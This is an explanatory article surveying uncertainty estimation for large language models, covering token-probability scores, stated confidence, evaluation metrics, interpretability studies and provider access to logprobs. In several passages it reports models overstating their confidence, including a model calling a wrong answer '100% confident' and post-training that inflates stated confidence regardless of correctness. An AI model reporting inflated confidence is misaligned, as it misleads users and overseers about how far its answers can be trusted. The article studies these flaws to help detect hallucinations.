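# Uncertainty estimation for large language models: what the surveys say about accuracy, cost, access and interpretability

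## Uncertainty scores, the surveys that compare them, and how they are judged

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Chatbots, coding assistants and question-answering systems run on LLMs. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the supplied documents. Readers can rarely tell from the wording that an answer is false. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and gets a definite answer that fails a fact check. When asked how confident it is, the model returns "100% confident".

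Uncertainty estimation, or uncertainty quantification, is the attempt to flag answers that may be wrong by giving each one a number, the uncertainty score. The score should be higher when the model is less sure of its answer. The simplest way to use it is to set a threshold. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates an answer, computes a confidence for it, and releases the answer only if the confidence reaches a preset level. Otherwise it replies "I do not know". A system can also pass the doubtful question to a person, as when a robot asks its operator for guidance. Both are forms of selective answering.

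### How a model produces an answer

An LLM reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

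Each of these probabilities depends on everything that came before. The probability of a whole answer $s$ with $N$ tokens, given a question $x$, is therefore a product:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit $z_k$ by $T$ before it applies softmax:

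$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens before the next token is drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

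These settings matter because many uncertainty scores measure how much sampled answers vary, which depends partly on the temperature. Xia and colleagues generate the answer being tested at a temperature of 0.1, then draw 20 more at a temperature of 1. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding for the answer and draws 20 samples at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9. A threshold tuned under one set of decoding settings may not suit another.

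A language model also assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, not to their meanings. "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" have separate probabilities, although a user would count them as the same answer.

### Uncertainty belongs to the question, confidence to one answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, separate two quantities that people often run together. Uncertainty, which they write $U(x)$, depends on the question alone and describes how widely the model's possible answers spread. Confidence, $C(x,s)$, concerns one particular answer $s$ and estimates the probability that this answer is correct. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

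$$U(x)=-\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\log p(s\mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when a single answer takes all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a question. The entropy, about 0.80 in natural logarithms, is a single score for the whole question. If the model's own probability serves as the confidence, each answer has its own score. An output can therefore have both low uncertainty and low confidence. For example, if two possible answers have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is only about 0.10, but about one run in fifty will return the second answer, whose confidence is 0.02. Liu and colleagues observe that this combination is much more common in text generation than in classification, because a classifier normally reports its top class while a language model often samples.

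Neither quantity is enough to tell whether an answer is right. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which the sampled answers all agree and are all wrong. They also make a distinction that affects all testing in this field. Confidence can be checked against whether the answer is right, but uncertainty, understood as the spread of the answers, has no ground truth because there is no known correct amount of spread.

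Researchers use the terms "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely. Shorinwa and colleagues say they treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use "uncertainty" both for a score given to a question and for a score given to a question together with one answer. Xia and colleagues picture the possible answers as a bell curve. They take its variance as the uncertainty and the inverse of that variance as an overall confidence, and they also define a separate confidence for each answer. This looseness is often harmless, because putting a minus sign in front of a confidence score turns it into an uncertainty score. It matters when a system must choose between several answers to the same question, because a question-level score is the same for all of them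 and can't help with the choice.

This literature repeatedly uses two older terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself, so training cannot remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of asking for tomorrow's temperature. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2 as 6 instead of 5. Liu and colleagues point out that variation among sampled answers can come from either source or both.

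### Three levels of access

What a user can compute depends on what the model's provider exposes. Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Text-only access, which the surveys call black-box. The user sees the output text and nothing else. It is still possible to ask the model how confident it is, or to sample several answers and compare them.
- Token-probability access, or gray-box. The user also sees the probabilities that the model gave to its output tokens, and sometimes other selected signals.
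- Full access, or white-box. The user can read the internal activations, the attention weights (which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) and the model's parameters. This normally means hosting the model oneself.

Not every survey keeps the middle level. Liu and colleagues use the label white-box for methods that read token probabilities as well as for those that read the model's internals, and so do Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. The difference matters to customers of a closed model because it determines which methods they can use. Kang and colleagues tested methods on GPT-4o-mini, which they could reach only through OpenAI's programming interface. They obtained results for several scores that need token probabilities, but none for the three scores that read activations or attention weights. A reader who skipped every method labelled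 white-box in the two-level surveys would miss scores that this interface supports.

Labels for individual methods also need checking. P(True), a well-known score, is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, although they describe it as using token probabilities. Liu and colleagues and Ou and colleagues list it as white-box. In the terms above, it needs token-probability access.

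### Nine surveys and what each one asks

The first surveys of uncertainty in LLMs appeared in 2024, before the six introduced above. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on matching confidence to actual accuracy. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares theory with practice and, according to Xia and colleagues, gives much of its space to older neural networks. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not enough for LLMs, and instead traces uncertainty through the stages of a model's life.

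| Survey | Date | Organizing question | Own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 2024 | How can confidence be calibrated, by task and access level? | None |
| Huang and colleagues | October 2024 | How does theory meet practice? | None |
| Beigi and colleagues | October 2024 | When in the model's life cycle does uncertainty arise? | None |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | September 2025 (first version 2024) | How can one estimate uncertainty in an LLM? | None; reviews datasets |
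| Xia and colleagues | 2025 | How can one estimate it while the model runs, without extra data or changes to the model? | 12 methods, one model, five datasets |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2025 | Which source does the uncertainty come from, and what does the estimate cost? | None; reviews datasets |
| Kang and colleagues | October 2025 | How can uncertainty reveal hallucinations? | 16 methods, two models, three datasets |
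| Ou and colleagues | June 2026 | Which step of generation introduces the randomness? | 21 methods, five models, three datasets |
| Liang and colleagues | November 2026 | Where in the model's computation does one observe uncertainty? | One experiment on how well each kind of signal predicts correctness; three models, three datasets |

The surveys address different questions, and they also classify the same methods differently. One example is semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy over the groups. Xia and colleagues place it in a separate class, semantic clustering. Kang and colleagues file it under both token probabilities and agreement between outputs. Liu and colleagues say it measures "prediction uncertainty" and requires several generations plus an additional model. Ou and colleagues call it a consensus-based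 method and trace it to decoding and token-level randomness. Liang and colleagues put it among the scores based on meanings, as opposed to token probabilities, hidden states (the vectors that pass between the network's layers) or the updates that individual components make to those vectors.

All of these placements are reasonable, but a scheme built around sources of uncertainty fits some methods badly. Ou and colleagues trace randomness to the input, the parameters, the token probabilities or the decoding step. In their table of methods, stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, has a dash in the column for sources. They explain that this estimate reflects the model's ability to assess itself, not a signal exposed by generation. Liang and colleagues notice a related inconsistency in several earlier surveys, including Beigi and colleagues', which frame their subject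 around sources or stages but then group the methods by type of algorithm.

For someone choosing a method, the class name is therefore less useful than knowing what access to the model the method needs and how many answers the model must generate. Kang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues record both in their method tables, subject to the caveat above about access labels. Kang and colleagues also record whether a method needs training on labelled data, which is often the harder requirement for a small organization to meet.

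### Nearly all tests ask whether the score predicts correct answers

Uncertainty defined as spread has no ground truth, so testers need something else to compare a score with. Liang and colleagues describe four possible targets. The first is correctness, meaning whether the answer matches a reference answer. The second is grounding, meaning whether the supplied documents support the answer and whether the model relied on them. The third is underspecification, meaning whether the question is ambiguous or has no valid answer. The fourth is faithfulness, meaning whether the output reflects what the model's computation indicates.

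Most studies test uncertainty scores against correctness. Of the 17 earlier surveys, benchmarks and position papers that Liang and colleagues compared, 16 use correctness as a target, and the other is a conceptual work with no target. Six of the 16 also consider underspecified questions, and three consider grounding. Of the 159 papers proposing methods that Liang and colleagues reviewed, 146 test against correctness, 11 against grounding, 6 against faithfulness and 3 against underspecification, with some papers counted more than once. A high test result in this field therefore nearly always means that the score separated right answers from wrong ones. It is not direct evidence that the score can be used to detect an ambiguous question or an answer that departs from a supplied document.

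The test also depends on who or what decides whether an answer is right. Multiple-choice answers are easy to label because the chosen letter either matches or doesn't, but free text is harder. Exact match requires the same string as the reference, and ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, so these measures can mark down a correct paraphrase. Other testers use a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, or ask an LLM to act as judge. Kang and colleagues warn that the judge model may have its own biases. Xia and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer the questions and to judge the answers, so a weakness in that model may have affected both. Liang and colleagues complain that many papers don't state their criterion and then compare results based on different definitions of correctness.

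### Measuring ranking and calibration

Once every answer is labeled right or wrong, ranking ability and calibration can be measured separately. Ranking ability is how well the score assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones, whatever its scale. Calibration is how closely each confidence level matches the share of answers at that level that are correct. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of answers, $u_i$ is the uncertainty score of answer $i$, $c_i$ is its confidence between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

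The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one sets a threshold, flags every answer whose uncertainty exceeds it, and plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged. Moving the threshold through all its values traces the curve. The area beneath it has a simple reading. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half:

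$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(u_{\text{wrong}}>u_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12\,P(u_{\text{wrong}}=u_{\text{right}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Rescaling the scores does not change the value as long as their order stays the same. The value also does not depend on how many answers are wrong, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about how many errors a deployed system will let through.

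The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to actual use. One rejects the most uncertain share $r$ of the answers and computes the accuracy $A(r)$ of those that remain. A good score makes the curve climb quickly. The area under it sums up the whole curve:

$$\mathrm{AUARC}=\int_0^1 A(r)\,dr$$

Random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so a useless score has an area equal to the model's accuracy. An accurate model therefore has a large area even with a useless score. On SciQ, a set of science questions that the model answered with about 95% accuracy, Xia and colleagues found similar areas for most of their methods. The prediction-rejection ratio, which Kang and colleagues report, corrects for this by subtracting the area for random rejection and dividing by the gain that a perfect ordering would give over random. A ratio of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means perfect.

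Some papers plot the error rate of the retained answers instead of their accuracy. Liang and colleagues point out that the area under that risk-coverage curve is simply 1 minus the AUARC and carries the same information. This affects how one reads the overall ranking of methods by Ou and colleagues, who average over seven metrics. They list AUARC under ranking and the risk-coverage area under a separate heading, coverage. Yet in their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two figures for a method add up to at least 99.9% on trivia and mathematics questions and to about 99.4% on programming problems. For a score based on the probability of the whole answer, the figures on the trivia questions are 22.51% and 77.48%. In effect, the same measurement enters the average twice. (Coverage more often refers to something else, a guarantee about how often a set of answers contains a correct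 one.)

Calibration needs different tools. A confidence is perfectly calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $c$, exactly the share $c$ is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. The tester sorts answers into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, commonly of equal width, compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in that bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

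$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible score is zero. The score depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall, because confidences that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low in the same bin.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

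The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so a poor score alone does not show which of the two is the problem.

ECE and the Brier score only make sense for numbers between 0 and 1 that can be read as probabilities. Entropy cannot be read as a probability and may have no upper limit, so a tester must first convert it, either by rescaling it to its observed range or by fitting a curve that maps scores to the accuracy seen on labelled answers. Kang and colleagues describe both approaches. An ECE reported for an entropy score therefore partly measures the quality of the conversion.

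### A model that is right 70% of the time

Liang and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy has zero calibration error but no value for ranking, and that a score can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Assigning a confidence of 0.7 to every answer matches the model's accuracy but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Assigning 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one separates them perfectly, but the average confidence is then far above the model's 70% accuracy.

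| Measure | 0.7 for every answer | 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.287 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.288 |

With the constant confidence, all 100 answers fall in one bin whose average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs, all of them ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

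The other method orders all 2,100 pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1. If all its confidences fall in one bin from 0.9 to 1, their average is 0.987 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is the difference, 0.287. With bins narrow enough to separate 0.98 from 0.99, the ECE rises to 0.301. The constant also has a better Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.288, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

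The effect on a user depends on the rule that turns the score into an action. Suppose releasing a wrong answer costs 10 units, human review costs 1 unit per answer, and the reviewer catches every error. Releasing an answer without review has the lower expected cost only if the chance of an error is below 10%, so the rule is to release answers with confidence above 0.9. With the constant score, all 100 answers go to review, at a cost of 100. With the perfectly ranked score, all 100 are released, including the 30 wrong ones, at a cost of 300. If the user had instead used some labelled answers to set the threshold at 0.985, only the 30 wrong answers would have gone to review, at a cost of 30.

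Poor calibration is thus the easier fault to fix, provided that labelled answers are available and resemble future ones. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 corrects the scores without changing their order. No such mapping can make the constant score distinguish between answers, because it is the same for every answer.

Published tests often cover only half of what the user in this example needs. Liang and colleagues found 146 method papers that test scores against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking metrics. Those results can show that a score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, but not that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance. Anyone adopting such a score has to set the threshold using labelled answers from their own application.

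## Signals from a single answer: token probabilities and stated confidence

The uncertainty scores that take the least compute need one answer from the model and at most one more short query. Some use the token probabilities the model already computes as it writes, and others come from asking the model to assess its own answer.

### Four scores from token probabilities

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and an LLM replies "It is Canberra." in four tokens, counting the full stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only two tokens had a nonzero probability at each step.

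| Token | Probability | Alternative | Entropy at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | The (0.5) | 0.693 |
| is | 0.9 | was (0.1) | 0.325 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | Sydney (0.4) | 0.673 |
| . | 0.9 | , (0.1) | 0.325 |

Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $N$ the number of tokens. The sequence probability, $p(s\mid x)$ in the previous section, is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.243. Its negative logarithm, 1.415, serves as an uncertainty score because it rises as the answer becomes less probable.

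Perplexity averages the logarithms over the tokens first:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

The perplexity here is 1.42. It would be 1 if the model had given every token a probability of 1. The inverse of perplexity, here 0.70, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of selective answering, uses that mean as a baseline confidence.

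Mean token entropy looks at the whole distribution at each step instead of only the chosen token. With $p_{i,k}$ as the probability of vocabulary token $k$ at step $i$, it is

$$\bar H=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

In the example, the mean entropy is 0.504. If sampling had produced "Sydney" at the third step, the sequence probability would have dropped to 0.162, but the mean entropy would still be 0.504 as long as the final step stayed the same, so it would not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

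The last score is the probability of the least likely token, $\min_i p_i$, with a lower value meaning more uncertainty. It is used because one wrong name or date can make a whole answer false, and an average may hide that word's low probability. In the example, however, the least likely token is "It", with a probability of 0.5, rather than a name or date.

### Length and wording distort these scores

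The user in this example cares only whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney. The even split between "It" and "The" affects only the phrasing, but sequence probability, perplexity and entropy all count it as uncertainty, and the least-likely-token score marks it as the weakest point of the answer.

Length causes a separate problem. The four-token reply, a bare "Canberra" and the padded "The capital city of the country of Australia is Canberra" all make the same claim, and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 in each. In this example, each word of the padded version is one token, and every word before "Canberra" has a probability of 0.99, with a single alternative.

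| Score | "Canberra" | "It is Canberra." | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Least likely token | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Sequence probability never rises as an answer gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. On a test set with answers of mixed length, it therefore partly measures length. Perplexity and mean entropy remove that penalty, but they let a long run of easy words dilute the effect of one doubtful word. A padded answer can then look almost certain by perplexity.

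### Weighting the tokens by relevance

Two methods keep the average but give more weight to the words that carry the answer. Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed SAR, named after their paper *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. SAR removes one token at a time and uses a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. If removing a token hardly changes the meaning, the token has low relevance. With $s_{-i}$ for the answer without token $i$, the relevance and the score are

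$$r_i=1-\mathrm{sim}\bigl((x,s),(x,s_{-i})\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{SAR}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\log p_i$$

This is the token-level part of the method. The full version also compares several sampled answers, so it is no longer a single-answer score.

MARS, which Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues introduced in 2024, is short for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring. It uses a small trained model to estimate how much each part of the reply contributes to answering the question. These importance values $u_i$ add up to 1. MARS then mixes them half and half with equal weights:

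$$\mathrm{MARS}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{2N}+\frac{u_i}{2}$$

Suppose both methods find that "Canberra" carries 85% of the relevance in the four-token reply and 82% in the padded one, with the rest spread evenly. Expressing every score as an average token probability makes them comparable:

| Average token probability | "Canberra" | "It is Canberra." | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
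| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MARS weights | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| SAR weights | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Both corrections bring the padded reply's score closer to 0.6. MARS changes the score less because half of each weight doesn't depend on relevance, which also makes it less sensitive to errors in the importance estimates.

SAR and MARS add a modest amount of computation. SAR needs a similarity comparison for each token, and MARS needs a pass through a model much smaller than the LLM. Neither method helps if the underlying probability is misleading. If the LLM assigns a probability of 0.95 to a false name, the answer will get a confident score however the other words are weighted.

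### P(True): turning the answer into a true-or-false question

Length and wording matter much less when the whole answer is a single token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), turns any answer into a question of that kind.

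The user gets an answer, then gives the model the question and that answer in a second prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True", or of the letter that stands for it, as the next token. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so many implementations divide this score by the combined probability of the two verdicts. If "True" gets 0.60 and "False" gets 0.20, the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

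The second query adds only one output token, although the model has to process both the question and the answer again. P(True) scores a particular answer, so it can rank "Canberra" against "Sydney", which mean token entropy could not do in the example above. Its main weakness is that the same model both answers and checks, so a learned error that produces a wrong answer can also produce a high probability for "True".

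A customer with text-only access can approximate P(True) by asking for the verdict many times and counting how often it is "True", but paying for the repeated queries means the method is no longer cheap.

### Asking for a confidence in numbers or words

Stated confidence needs only the output text, so it is common with closed models. Users can ask for a number or for a phrase such as "highly likely". They can ask in the same prompt as the question, as in Zong and colleagues' experiments, or in a second prompt after the model answers.

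*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a typical second prompt. The model receives the question, the four answer options and its earlier answer, and must reply with one of ten classes, without reasoning or explanation. The classes run from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), and include "Likely" (0.6 to 0.7) and "Very good chance" (0.7 to 0.8).

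Giving a numeric range for each phrase defines its intended meaning. Free hedges such as "probably" or "I think" have no stated range, and people interpret them differently. Even with ranges, the tester has to pick one number for each class. Kumaran and colleagues use the midpoint, so "Almost certain" counts as 0.95 and no answer can get a confidence of 1. That choice causes part of any calibration error measured this way.

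A model may not hedge unless prompted. Kumaran and colleagues searched their dataset of short trivia answers for words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" and found none.

### How a model arrives at the confidence it states

It is unclear what a stated confidence measures. The model could work out a number when asked for one, report something it had already computed about the answer, or give little more than a readout of the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a DeepMind model whose internal activations anyone can read. Most of their experiments used trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and a ten-class prompt that allowed no reasoning.

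The design relies on the order in which the network reads. The prompt contains the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the instructions about confidence, ending in a colon after which the model names a confidence class. The computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so the computation at the line break cannot depend on the request for a confidence. If the line break already carries a confidence signal, the model computed that signal before reading the request.

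The researchers found the direction in the activations that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. They then added that direction, or its low-confidence counterpart, at one position and one layer at a time. Doing this at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Doing it at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the position from which the model had begun its answer.

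In another experiment, they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other questions, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought the confidence partly back up.

The researchers tested whether the line break stores only the content of the answer, from which later layers compute a confidence. They replaced the line-break activations in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the visible question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

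The researchers traced the route of this information by cutting connections inside the network. With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the final colon's connection to the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated digits, no more than a control cut did. Cutting the colon's connection to the line break changed about 21%. With the longer ten-class prompt, cutting the connection to the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the hundred or more instruction tokens between the two had already passed the information along.

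The same pattern appeared with a 0 to 100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. It was less clear in Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Disrupting the line break alone had little effect in that model because the written reasoning also carried confidence information. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval of a stored signal the dominant pathway but allow that other pathways contribute.

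Six measures derived from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break, read at layer 40, explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence on timing, because the additional variation could come from anything that leads a model to state higher or lower numbers, including habits unrelated to correctness. Gemma's stated confidence also ranked answers less well than the average log-probability of their tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

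*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a small set of network components raises a model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably, although stronger adjustments appeared to disrupt other useful computation. This is compatible with the earlier account, because a model can form a partly informative signal when it finishes an answer and then inflate it before stating its confidence.

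### Overconfidence, round numbers and the wording of the request

Stated confidence is most clearly inflated in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Cacioli on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, these models gave a near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Entropy computed from the token probabilities of a single answer separated right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence did.

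When a model gives most of its answers the same high confidence, its scores are close to the constant score in the previous section. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives 90 of its answers the same maximum confidence, the AUROC is highest when the other ten answers are all wrong. Even then, 20 of the 30 wrong answers are tied with the right ones, so the AUROC cannot exceed 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.67.

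Round numbers add to the ties in stated confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that stated percentages lay mostly between 80 and 100 and were usually multiples of five. A scale from 0 to 100 may therefore have only four or five values in practice, and there may be no threshold that selects the most doubtful 10% of answers for review.

The response format also affects how often a model overstates its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested the same model with different response formats in scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could express uncertainty in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number. On the numeric scale, where 5 meant certain, the model assigned most of the probability to the token "5" even in these scenarios,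 so averaging over the probabilities of the possible digits, a common way to get a finer score, would not have helped much.

Larger models can do better than this. Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the ten-class scale, though it favoured the upper end, and had an expected calibration error of 0.12. With the short prompt and digits from 0 to 9, the error was 0.17 and the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Kumaran and colleagues tested the short prompt on a separate set of questions, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

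Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a set weighted towards little-known facts. The prompt said that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 0.7. It also listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The model answered about 56% of the questions, with a calibration error of 0.147. When the researchers removed the payoffs and principles and kept the same share of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence, the error was 0.202. The payoffs and principles improved calibration but not the choice of which questions to answer, since 35.5% of the answers were wrong with them and 32.3% without them.

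A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects across models. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 0.2%, so a prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again on another.

### Post-training can damage calibration

After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This post-training can weaken the link between token probabilities and accuracy. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the calibration error for GPT-4's choices on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

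Stated confidence became attractive partly for this reason. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, which cites that result, adds that stated confidence is still too high with simple prompts.

Post-training may also cause some of that excess. *Wired for Overconfidence* cites earlier findings that RLHF can worsen stated overconfidence and that RLHF-trained models are often more overconfident than their original versions. Its own experiments used only instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show whether the components that inflate confidence existed before that tuning. It is safer for users to recheck calibration after every model update, even when the model's name barely changes.

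### Which providers return token probabilities

The scores differ in what they require from the provider:

| Signal | Added work | What the user must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, least likely token | None | The probability of each output token |
| Mean token entropy | None | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary; the top few give an approximation |
| SAR (token level) | One similarity comparison per token | The probability of each output token |
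| MARS | One pass through a small model | The probability of each output token |
| P(True) | One short query | The probability of the verdict |
| Stated confidence | A few output tokens or one short query | Text only |

Programming interfaces return token probabilities as logarithms, which developers call logprobs. Access to them has become patchy, especially for reasoning models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells users to drop any request for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, so their users have to choose between reasoning and logprobs. The stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it, so they offer no token probabilities.

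Requests for token probabilities can fail even when the provider officially allows them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three failed with a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives per step. A customer could still have computed perplexity during that fault, but could not have estimated token entropy. In another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer tried to use logprobs as a confidence score for classification labels. The list of logprobs came back empty whenever the developer switched on structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format.

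Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models and then withdrew them from newer ones. Dong (2025) announced them on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Google's *Content generation parameters* used to list them among the advanced settings but no longer does. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.x models no longer return them.

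Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token log probabilities (logprobs) and always leaves that field of the response empty. It ignores most unsupported settings without an error message, so a developer who switches providers should check that the response includes logprobs.

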